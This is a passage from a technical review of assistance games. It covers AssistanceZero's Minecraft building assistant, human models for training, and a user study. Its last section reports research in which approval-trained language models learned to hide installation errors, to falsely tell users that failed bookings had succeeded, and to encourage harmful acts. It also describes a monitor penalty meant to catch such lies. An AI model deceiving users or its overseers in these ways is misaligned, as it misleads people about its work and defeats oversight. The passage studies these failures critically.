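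| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the person took 42 fewer actions than when working alone, and the house was 9 percentage points closer to completion. The person built about 53% of the house instead of 70.8%, so roughly two-thirds of what the assistant built replaced work the person would have done, and the rest was extra. The person took about 3.0 actions per percentage point of the house, compared with 2.8 alone. Some of the difference may come from the person removing the assistant's mistakes.

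The last row of the table uses only the policy head, which picks an action without looking ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues ran this test to check that AssistanceZero did not beat PPO just by computing more before each action, and the results matched those with search within the margin of error. By the end of training, the policy head had apparently learned what it could from the search. The assistant therefore needs little computing power to run. For computers without a graphics card, the instructions on PyPI recommend a single simulation, which amounts to sampling from the policy head. An older graphics card can run roughly twenty simulations in real time, and so few may hardly change the policy head's choices. A much longer search might still help.

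Training was less evenly matched. AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds of 16,384 steps, and PPO for only 300. AssistanceZero also ran 100 simulations per step, about 820 million in total, while PPO ran its network once per step. Two-thirds more experience probably would not have closed the gap between 7.2% and 27.0%, since most versions of PPO built almost nothing. But the comparison does not show what PPO could do with the same amount of computation.

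Memory was essential for AssistanceZero, although PPO had done slightly better without it. Without the memory layers, AssistanceZero's share of the house was −0.6%, and the person took 192 actions. A network without memory has no record of the order in which the person worked or which blocks used to be in a cell. Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to help because the goal is hidden, but they didn't test what information the network has to retain.

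They also didn't test an assistant that uses the goal head without any search in training, for example by always taking the action with the highest expected immediate reward. Their results show that prediction and search work well together, but not how much each contributes. Adding goal prediction to PPO in the earlier attempt lowered the assistant's share, which suggests that prediction helps only if the method for choosing actions uses it directly.

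### What the theory can guarantee

No theorem guarantees how close AssistanceZero comes to a best response. Its predictions may be wrong for histories that were rare in training, and 100 simulations cover only a tiny fraction of possible futures. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that it performs well in experiments, but that provably optimal learning in assistance games had remained an open problem. Their paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, solves a version of that problem.

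Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game of $T$ rounds in which only the person sees each round's goal and each reward is between 0 and 1. They give efficient algorithms for both players that guarantee a total reward of at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, so its average per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

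The person's algorithm repeatedly calculates a good joint plan from the goals so far and follows the person's half of it. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the person can take, and each learner finds by trial and error which reply gives the highest reward. These learners need time to adjust whenever the plan changes, so the person's algorithm changes it only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. Adjusting to $p$ changes adds about $\sqrt{Tp}$ to the shortfall, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. If the players agree in advance on a code that signals each new plan through a sequence of the person's actions, the shortfall grows only with $\sqrt{T}$.

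The 63% comes from a problem about covering as many goals as possible. Suppose the person wants one of six items, all equally likely, and can press one of two buttons. The assistant can bring one of three trays, which hold items 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 2 to 5. The best plan assigns the first two trays to the two buttons and always succeeds. A method that repeatedly picks the tray covering the most remaining items starts with the third tray, can then cover only one more item, and succeeds five times out of six. With many trays and buttons, checking every combination takes far too long. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, in general, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which most researchers doubt.

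These guarantees depend on conditions that the Minecraft game doesn't meet. The person has to follow the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins. If the goals could depend on the players' actions, every algorithm would lose at least a sixth of a point per round in some games with three goals and two actions for the person. Each goal also lasts for only one exchange, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with a single goal for future work.

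The bound is also very loose for large games, because it grows with $M_H^{5/4} M_A^{3/4}$. With 20,000 actions for each player, that factor is 4 × 10⁸. Even without the constant and logarithmic factors, the bound would be uninformative until the players had completed more than 10³⁴ rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think this dependence on the number of actions could be improved.

Lazarski and Fisac prove a stronger result for a narrower class of games. Their one-round method finds an optimal pair of policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. It starts with a person who builds as if alone and a robot that interprets the person's moves on that assumption. It then works out what a person who anticipated this robot would do, and finally how a robot should interpret that person. One round is not enough in general, but they prove that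 it is enough when the person's best actions for each goal are not best for any other goal, and when choosing them lets the team do as well as it would if the robot already knew the goal. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational.

The block-building example meets these conditions, because a person who wants the shape that allows either move loses nothing by always placing the next block on top. So a block placed beside the stack can indicate only the other shape. The method checks the conditions before it returns an answer and reports failure if they don't hold.

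In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the conditions fail because the person gives up 0.02 of reward to send a useful signal. They also fail whenever the person has more possible goals than actions, since each goal needs its own action. The Minecraft game has far more possible houses than actions, so the person has to reveal the plan over many moves.

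## How should the simulated human behave?

AssistanceZero trains its assistant with a simulated person, and the assistant adapts to how that simulation behaves. If the simulation builds in ways that people don't, the assistant learns to respond to behaviour it will never see in real use, and it misreads what real people do.

### Training with the wrong partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, measured this effect in Overcooked, the cooking game that Myers and colleagues later used to test empowerment. Two players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook and deliver it, and both earn 20 points per soup. Programs had already mastered competitive games such as Go by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. An opponent who plays worse than the copies only makes a competitive game easier to win,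 but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game lowers the score for both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks an option worth 8 if its partner follows with the right move, as a perfect partner would. The actual partner makes a different move, and the pair gets 1.

The researchers recorded people playing in pairs, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a human model on each half by behaviour cloning. They used PPO to train an agent as a best response to one model and tested it with the other. This agent did much better than agents trained by self-play or in a population of other agents. Those agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the test model they had trouble matching the score of a program that imitated people.

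Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a clone did best in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest, and its overall advantage was statistically significant. The self-play agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for that soup while the person filled the bottom pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen they would walk only one way round and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

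Practising with a clone might have helped only because clones act more randomly, which exposes the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues doubted this but suggested testing it by training one self-play agent on many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained such an agent in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent learned without human data, yet it outscored population-trained agents when playing with real people, who also rated it the best partner.

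Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners as well. They trained six agents by self-play across many kitchens, kept copies from early, middle and late in training, and trained a final agent to cooperate with all of them. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, this final agent scored higher than five alternatives, including Jha's method. None of the five had trained with a model of real people, so the study does not show whether recordings would have improved the results.

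Both players in Overcooked know they are making soup, but an assistant in the Minecraft game also has to infer the person's hidden plan from their moves. Training with varied artificial partners can teach it to do that only if some of them reveal their plans the way people do.

### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, all with access to the plan of the house. They trained two of these to maximise reward when building houses alone, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero.

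Three of the models are clones trained on recordings of 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the games the person built alone. In the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan, and the two could watch each other but not talk. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18. The last three models use piKL to add planning to each clone.

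The researchers scored each model by cross entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did. A lower score is better. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone.

| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
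| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 15%, which is good when there are thousands of possible moves. An error of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000. Spreading probability evenly over all 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9, so the PPO builder predicts people worse than blind guessing, because it assigns high probability to moves that people rarely make.

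### Why the clones are accurate but slow

The best clone predicts people better than any other model, but after ten minutes it has built about half as much as they have. Cross entropy measures one prediction at a time, each from a position that a real person reached, but when the clone builds alone, it has to continue from the results of its own earlier moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate when a simulated human is trained to imitate recordings of people. If it puts a block in the wrong place, for example, the recordings contain few scenes like the new one, so its next move is less reliable and may take it further from anything it has seen. The clones of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

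Chess shows a similar gap. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a family of programs that imitate players at different levels. The version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than they are, probably because strong players look further ahead than a program that only predicts the next move. The versions for weak players can be stronger than the people they copy, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes.

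A clone that predicts people's moves better therefore doesn't necessarily build better. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the clone's memory, its prediction error rose from 1.89 to 2.13, but it built about as much in 20 minutes. Memory probably helps prediction because the first few moves reveal something about who is playing, such as how skilled they are. The game's formal definition lets the person's choices depend only on the state and the goal, but these results suggest that real builders' choices also depend on other things.

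### How piKL combines habit and planning

piKL gives the clone the ability to look ahead. It runs the same kind of tree search as AssistanceZero but replaces the policy head's probabilities with the clone's. Since the simulated person can see the plan, the search can calculate the true reward of each block.

In the selection formula, the constant *c* multiplies the clone's probabilities. A large *c* keeps the search close to what the clone would do, and a small one lets it pursue reward. Jacob and colleagues explain that the result approximates the policy $\pi$ that maximises

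$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where $\tau$ is the clone's policy, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and, for a fixed number of simulations, $\lambda$ grows with *c*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the clone has a 60% chance of stepping sideways, which is worth 0, and a 40% chance of placing a correct block, which is worth 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the chance of placing the block rises only to 42%. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 63%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 94%. The formula also gives some probability to every action the clone considers possible. An ordinary search gives none to actions it never tried, so the cross entropy would be infinite if a real person took even one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used the formula for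 both scoring and training.

They tried three values of *c* on the clone that had learned from all 18 games.

| Search constant *c* | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 60% | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 36% | 65% |
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% |
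| People | – | – | 42% | 80% |

They chose 30, which nearly doubles the clone's output after ten minutes and adds only 0.09 to its error on people building alone.

In chess and Go, search improved prediction as well as play. Jacob and colleagues found that it raised the share of correctly predicted moves by players rated 1900 to 1999 from 53.2% to 54.3%, and with some settings it also beat the plain imitator in more than 90% of games. In Minecraft, search made prediction slightly worse, especially when the person had a helper. This may be partly because the Minecraft version of piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing. Planning this way won't lead a simulated builder to leave the far wall for its helper, though the underlying clone may have learned to do so from the assisted games.

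### Pairing every assistant with every builder

To find out which model makes the best training partner, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models, then paired every assistant with every model for 100 games. The table shows how many blocks the simulated person placed or broke in some of these pairings, and the last column gives the median over all eight partners.

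| Assistant trained with | Partner: clone, all games | Partner: piKL, all games | Median partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 250 | 241 |
| PPO | 191 | 230 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 192 | 215 | 212 |
| Clone, all games | 166 | 204 | 201 |
| piKL, all games | 159 | 183 | 182 |

Assistants trained with the reward-maximising builders helped least. The assistant trained with piKL saved the kind of builder it trained with 67 actions, compared with 20 for the one trained with PPO. The piKL assistant also did at least as well with the clone as the clone's own assistant, although the seven-action gap is within the likely margin of error for 100 games. The clone's assistant may have done no better because a clone leaves much of the house unfinished, which gives its assistant less practice with the later stages of building.

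The PPO builder needed more actions with every assistant, between 401 and 537 compared with 389 alone. The builder finishes almost the whole house within five minutes, so an assistant has little time to learn the plan, and its wrong guesses probably add more actions than its right ones save.

The assistants trained with the three piKL models had medians of 176 to 182, too close to rank. Laidlaw and colleagues used the model based on all 18 games for the rest of their experiments because it predicted people best of the three. But the six clones and piKL models all come from the same recordings of five people. The cross-test therefore shows that an assistant can work with a different kind of model of those people, which is easier than working with a different person.

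### Do people act near-rationally?

Many human models assume that people mostly choose the best action and make random errors. The PPO builder behaves roughly this way because its training included a bonus for varied choices. Models based on this assumption are very poor at predicting human Minecraft builders' moves and matching their speed.

People still build towards the goal, but reward is a poor guide to the order they build in. A house can be built in an enormous number of nearly equally good sequences, and people favour a few of them. In the houses that Chen and colleagues analysed, people placed most blocks right next to the previous one. An agent that learns by maximising reward settles on a different order, so an assistant trained with it learns to rely on the wrong clues about a person's goal. piKL does well because it keeps people's habits and adds a moderate amount of planning,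 so people seem to pursue goals in a particular way that a designer has to learn from data.

This is evidence against two specific models more than against every theory of rational behaviour. A model that counted the effort of walking and looking around, or that fitted the amount of randomness to the recordings, might predict much better. The AlphaZero builder was also at a disadvantage because its training penalised every step spent doing nothing, while a real person may well pause to study the blueprint. But the result suggests that assistants such as CLIPS, which infer goals by assuming near-rational planning, may do less well on larger tasks, where there are more ways to be rational and people use few of them.

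### What the recordings leave out

Five people are too few to represent the range of players. The clone's memory may let it imitate a mixture of skill levels, but only those in the sample. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) suggests a way to get more from limited data. It uses piKL at several strengths to imitate players of different skill, then trains a partner for them, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used a single strength.

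The recordings also cover only one task, with the finished house displayed on the screen. Nobody had to remember the plan or change their mind, so the model does not represent people who are still learning their own tastes. Like the recorded pairs, it also does not speak. An assistant trained with it therefore gets no practice with instructions, which revealed more about the goal than movements did in the CLIPS puzzles. A language model playing the user could provide those instructions.

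The simulated builder also never gets used to its assistant. It can react to what has happened in the current game, but it starts the next one with the same habits. Carroll and colleagues saw real players adapt within minutes. In a cramped kitchen, self-play agents always carried the soup to the serving point by the same route, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The researchers think this adaptation is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with clones.

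In an assistance game, a fixed human model could underestimate how well an assistant with odd but consistent habits would work with people, who could learn those habits. Training with a fixed model also gives the assistant no reason to be predictable, because the model never learns to predict it. Carroll and colleagues propose periodically recording people with the current assistant and retraining the human model on those recordings. This would let the model follow people as they adapt, though each round needs new recordings.

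## Did the trained assistant help real people?

AssistanceZero learned by helping a simulated builder modeled on recordings of only five people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with assistants trained by imitation, first in simulation and then with 16 people, to see whether it was useful outside the simulator.

### Copying the builder and copying a helper

Code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot rely on models that learned to continue programs from code people had already written. Training a similar assistant for Minecraft required many building sessions, so Laidlaw and colleagues had their best clone play 10,000 games with houses from the training set. They then deleted the house plans from the records and trained a network with memory to predict the builder's next action. Because the clone had seen the plans, its actions still reflected them, so the network could learn what houses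 usually look like and in what order people build them.

This pretrained assistant does what it predicts the person would do next. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled its actions at a temperature of 0.3, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the network gives waiting a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% evenly over 40 possible blocks. The chance of waiting then rises to 98%. If the whole 80% is on one block, the assistant places that block 99% of the time. It therefore builds when the next move is obvious and otherwise mostly waits.

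The other rival assistant was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of chatbot training in which a pretrained model learns to imitate examples of good assistance. It learned from the helper's moves in the nine recorded games with an experienced helper, which show how a skilled person helps without seeing the plan. The human model had learned from the builder's moves in the same games.

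Laidlaw and colleagues tuned this rival by trying 540 settings, which combined three ways of initialising the network, five lengths of training, three learning rates, three sampling temperatures and two on-off options. They trained an assistant with each setting, tested it in 100 games with the clone, ran the best 20 for another 1,000 games each and kept the one that built the largest share of the house. The chosen setting used the longest training and the lowest learning rate they tried, so a wider search might have found a somewhat better one.

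### The test in simulation

The assistants then worked with the piKL builder, the human model that adds planning to the clone, on houses from the test set.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% |

The pretrained and SFT assistants saved the person four or five actions, about the margin of error. AssistanceZero saved 66, or 27%. With its help, the person built 66.6% of the house in 179 actions. That is 2.7 actions per percentage point, the same rate as when building alone, so the assistant's mistakes cannot have made the person take many extra actions.

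Laidlaw and colleagues report running 1,000 games with each assistant, but the margins of error for AssistanceZero are about three times as wide as the others, roughly what 100 games would give. Even so, AssistanceZero's lead is far too large to be chance.

AssistanceZero had an advantage because it had trained with this simulated builder and the other assistants had not, but that can't explain its whole lead. In the earlier cross-test, it also saved actions for builders it had never worked with, including the clone that had produced the pretraining data.

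### Sixteen people, five builds each

Each of the 16 participants received a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between participants. Only the participants could see the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues say on their project page that the human helper had not seen the houses before either.

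Someone who builds the same house five times gets better at it, which would give an advantage to whichever condition came last. To balance this out, the researchers used a Latin square, an arrangement in which every condition takes every position equally often. Each condition came first for four of the 16 people, second for four others, and so on.

Participants in this single-blind study knew they would have assistants, but not what the assistants were or whether they differed. They may still have guessed which one was a person from the way it moved. The expert was Micah Carroll, who led the Overcooked study and was not a co-author of this one. The human benchmark is therefore one skilled player's performance, and another expert might have scored higher or lower.

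After each build, participants answered questions about their own performance and the assistant's. They rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With 16 people, intervals this wide imply that participants' ratings of the same helper typically differed by about a point. The gaps between the helpers are still probably not due to chance. Assuming the ratings are independent, AssistanceZero's lead over SFT is about five standard errors, and the expert's lead over AssistanceZero is about two and a half.

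Laidlaw and colleagues call the AssistanceZero assistant "nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant" in a figure caption, but describe a sizeable gap when discussing the same results. The second description fits the numbers better, since AssistanceZero covered about 60% of the distance from the SFT assistant to the expert.

The researchers also counted how many blocks each participant placed or broke. Because larger houses take more blocks, they divided this count by the number that participant had needed alone. The count includes blocks that participants broke because the assistant had put them in the wrong place. Participants placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

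That test was one-sided, so it checked only for a reduction. This is reasonable when the hypothesis is that the assistant saves work, but it makes a significant result easier to get. Suppose the average saving were 10% and savings varied between people with a standard deviation of 20%. With 16 people, the average would be two standard errors from zero, which passes a one-sided test (the threshold is about 1.75) but fails a two-sided one (about 2.13). Laidlaw and colleagues show the actual spread in a chart but don't state the average saving in the text, so the 27% from the simulation shouldn't be assumed to hold for people.

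### What the assistant did

The researchers highlight that the assistant dug foundations, finished roofs and undid repeated mistakes, such as the stone walls that were one block too high, without being programmed to do so. In the roof example, the player started the roof and then moved to another part of the house, while the assistant worked out the structure and continued building.

Helping with a roof requires knowing more about the plan than helping with a foundation, because the assistant has to guess the roof's shape and material. But roofs are regular, so it can infer much of the rest from the first row. The final decorations depend on details that a builder's earlier moves may not reveal, and none of the three examples involves decorations.

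Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. They reported that breaking one or two wrong blocks was enough to make it remove several others. This matters because a person who has to undo every wrong block separately soon loses whatever the assistant saved. Participants said the SFT assistant was not helpful at all.

The researchers chose the examples and don't report how often each behaviour occurred. Their project page has complete recordings of two of the 16 participants under all four conditions, so viewers can at least see the ordinary moments as well as the chosen ones.

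### Was SFT a fair opponent?

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an RLHF assistant. They argue that RLHF is normally set up for a single agent, while their Minecraft building game has two. In chatbot training, annotators compare conversations that differ only in the last message, and the Minecraft equivalent would be to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions only change its position, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. They add that in language models, supervised fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF.

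The objection about two players is weak, because PPO and AssistanceZero both trained on the one-player problem that remains once the human model is fixed. Judges could also compare recordings of whole games instead of single moves, as the BASALT judges did, although that would be slow and expensive.

The analogy with language models is doubtful too. SFT works well for chatbots partly because it starts from a model trained on a very wide range of human writing. The Minecraft network was pretrained on games played by a clone that builds more slowly than people do. The clone also built alone, so the pretraining games included no examples of working with anyone else.

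An RLHF assistant might still have done badly. PPO had access to the true reward and built at most 7.2% of the house, and a reward estimated from people's judgments would be less accurate. But RLHF starts its reinforcement learning from the SFT model, which already places some useful blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues report no PPO run that started there. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero beat the first stages of the standard recipe. In their lay summary on the ICML conference page, Laidlaw and colleagues go further and describe the competing assistant as trained with techniques similar to ChatGPT's, but it had no RLHF stage.

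The two methods also trained on very different amounts of data. SFT had nine games from a single expert, at most 13,500 steps if the recordings kept to the game's limit of 1,500. AssistanceZero practised for about 8.2 million steps. This is partly a point in AssistanceZero's favour, because both methods began with the same 18 recorded games and it got far more out of them by turning them into a partner it could practise with. If expert help is expensive to record, a method that needs little of it has an advantage.

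AssistanceZero also learned from the actual plans, which the researchers had removed from the imitators' pretraining data. Its advantage may come from playing the assistance game, learning to predict the plan, or both. The researchers did not test an imitator that also learned to predict the plan, or an SFT assistant trained on several hundred expert games, either of which would help separate these explanations.

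### Fewer actions and less effort

According to the lay summary, the assistant let people build houses "with less effort". The study counted blocks placed and broken, but not walking, looking around, or pausing to see what the assistant was doing. A person who places 50 fewer blocks but spends the time checking the assistant's work may not find the job any easier. Time would be a useful second measure. *MindZero*, for example, scores its helper by how much sooner the person finishes.

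The survey makes up for some of this by covering the experience of being helped, which a count of blocks can't measure. Besides rating helpfulness, participants said how far they agreed that they preferred building with the assistant to building alone, that it understood their intentions, that they could predict what it would do, and that they wanted it to be more or less active. But their answers describe one session of a few minutes with each assistant, so they don't show whether people would still use the assistant after a week.

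The task also suited the assistant. The test houses were new to it, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so it could rely on patterns common to the whole collection. Those patterns would help much less with a player who had unusual taste or wanted to build a bridge.

Participants were copying a blueprint, like the players in the training recordings, so they had no reason to change their minds halfway through. Someone designing a house from scratch hesitates, tries things and takes them down again. An assistant that treats every broken block as a correction could respond by demolishing a wall the person meant to keep. The study doesn't show how often that would happen.

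None of this undermines the main finding that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated partner was useful to people it had not trained with. That was far from certain, since the assistants of Woodward and colleagues had sometimes misread people after training with a machine partner. Although sixteen participants are enough to detect a large effect, they are too few to show who benefits. A beginner may want quite different help from someone with a hundred hours of Minecraft practice, and the researchers did ask participants about their experience, but there were only a handful of people at each level.

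### Later work on the building game

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have repeated the human study or published a score on the Minecraft building game. Researchers still study assistance games but have chosen other problems, such as the two-shape task of Lazarski and Fisac and the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a public demonstration that copies the AssistanceZero setup, released by Gensyn, a company building a network for training AI models on many separate computers. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and infers the player's goal with a neural network and tree search. After each session, the program uses the player's own computer to train an updated assistant on the recording of that player's game. The player then uploads the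 new model to a public site.

In the original work, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant on many simulated games and gave it to strangers, whereas BlockAssist was meant to adapt to each user. A personal assistant could learn one player's habits, which a model based on five people can't represent. But it would have very little data, since one person might play a few dozen games at most, and AssistanceZero tended to overfit even with several hundred houses in its memory.

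Gensyn promised that every block a player placed would make its assistant smarter, but it published no measurements of how much the assistant helped. A leaderboard tracked users' progress, but that is weak evidence of whether they built faster or with fewer actions than they would have alone. Gensyn has since discontinued the project and keeps its documentation, *BlockAssist (Paused)*, online only for reference.

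A replication would not be very expensive. The code and trained models are public, the assistant runs in real time on an old graphics card, and the original participants each received a $20 gift card. Improving the design would be harder. A better study would recruit more participants, have them build houses they had planned themselves, time them, and compare the assistant with one trained using the full RLHF process.

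## Does sharing the human's goal remove the incentive to deceive?

In a study with 16 builders, Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the AssistanceZero assistant is useful. They also argue that training assistants through assistance games is safer because it removes incentives for deception. The assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal and not on their approval, so creating a false impression earns nothing by itself.

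Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight, the booking fails, and the person can't see the error. The payoffs might look like this:

| What the assistant reports | Approval it gets now | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| The booking failed | −1 | 0 |
| The booking succeeded | +1 | −5 |

RLHF trains on the middle column, where lying scores 2 points higher than honesty. An assistance game trains on the last column, where honesty scores 5 points higher than lying because a person who knows about the failure can book another flight.

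### How training on approval teaches deception

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. Write $x$ for everything that happened, $o(x)$ for the part the person saw, and $G$ for the true return. The person has a belief $B$ about what lies behind the part they saw, and judges the work by its average return under that belief:

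$$G_{\text{obs}}(x) = \sum_{x'} B(x' \mid o(x))\,G(x')$$

Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return and trains the model to do work that looks good to them.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the person reads a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose a working installation is worth 4, an untouched computer 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because the person discovers it later. Half of all installations fail. An agent that leaves errors visible earns 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, and the person rates it at 1 too. An agent that hides errors earns only 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. But if the person thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means an untouched computer, they value it at −0.3, so they rate the second agent at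 1.85. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would stop doing so only if the person thought an empty log had more than a two-thirds chance of hiding a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's work looks better than it would under the truly best policy and the person overestimates it by more. They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the person from underestimating its work. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves the log empty and the person tends to read an empty log as laziness, the agent learns to print long logs that the person would prefer not to see. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

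They prove that if events fully determine what the person sees, and RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also depends on the person not knowing how the agent behaves. Someone who knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would know how often an empty log hides a failure, so their feedback would be right on average.

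In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on feedback from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs up and less of what had earned a thumbs down. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour in all four kinds of conversation they tried.

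In one case, a booking assistant's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly to news of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In conversations modelled on therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users had said they were tempted and would welcome the encouragement.

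The simulated users in these experiments were easier to exploit than most people are. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

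The remedies Williams and colleagues tried didn't work reliably. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. The users were all simulated, though they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

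### Deception in feedback-trained models since 2025

Later research shows that feedback training can also reduce deception, depending on what the task rewards. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared instruction-tuned models, which have typically been through RLHF, with their base models. Deception fell by as much as 70% in conversations about nutrition and 24% in conversations about charity, where accuracy helped with the task. In a housing task, where misleading the partner could help, deception rose by 32% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 235% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The comparison covers all of instruction tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human approval.

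*Machine Bullshit* (2025) isolates the effect of RLHF by testing Llama-3-8B immediately before and after it. The trained model made more overly positive claims, and the increase was larger when the model had no information about a feature than when it had been told something negative (p < 0.0001). Lang's theory predicts something similar, because a confident claim doesn't reduce approval when nobody can check it.

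Researchers are also trying to repair approval-based training by keeping the approval score and adding a penalty for deception. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), the agent receives a score $R_{\text{obs}}(o)$ based only on the work the evaluator sees. A monitor reads the full record and writes a critique of any deception, and a fixed program checks the critique and produces a score $V$. The agent's total reward is $R_{\text{obs}} - \lambda V$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If a false report gains 2 points of approval and a confirmed deception has $V = 1$, then $\lambda$ must be above 2 to outweigh the gain from lying, or above 4 if the monitor catches only half of the lies. The method therefore depends on how many deceptions the monitor can find, while an assistance game is meant to remove the gain from deception altogether.

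### When a helpful assistant hides things

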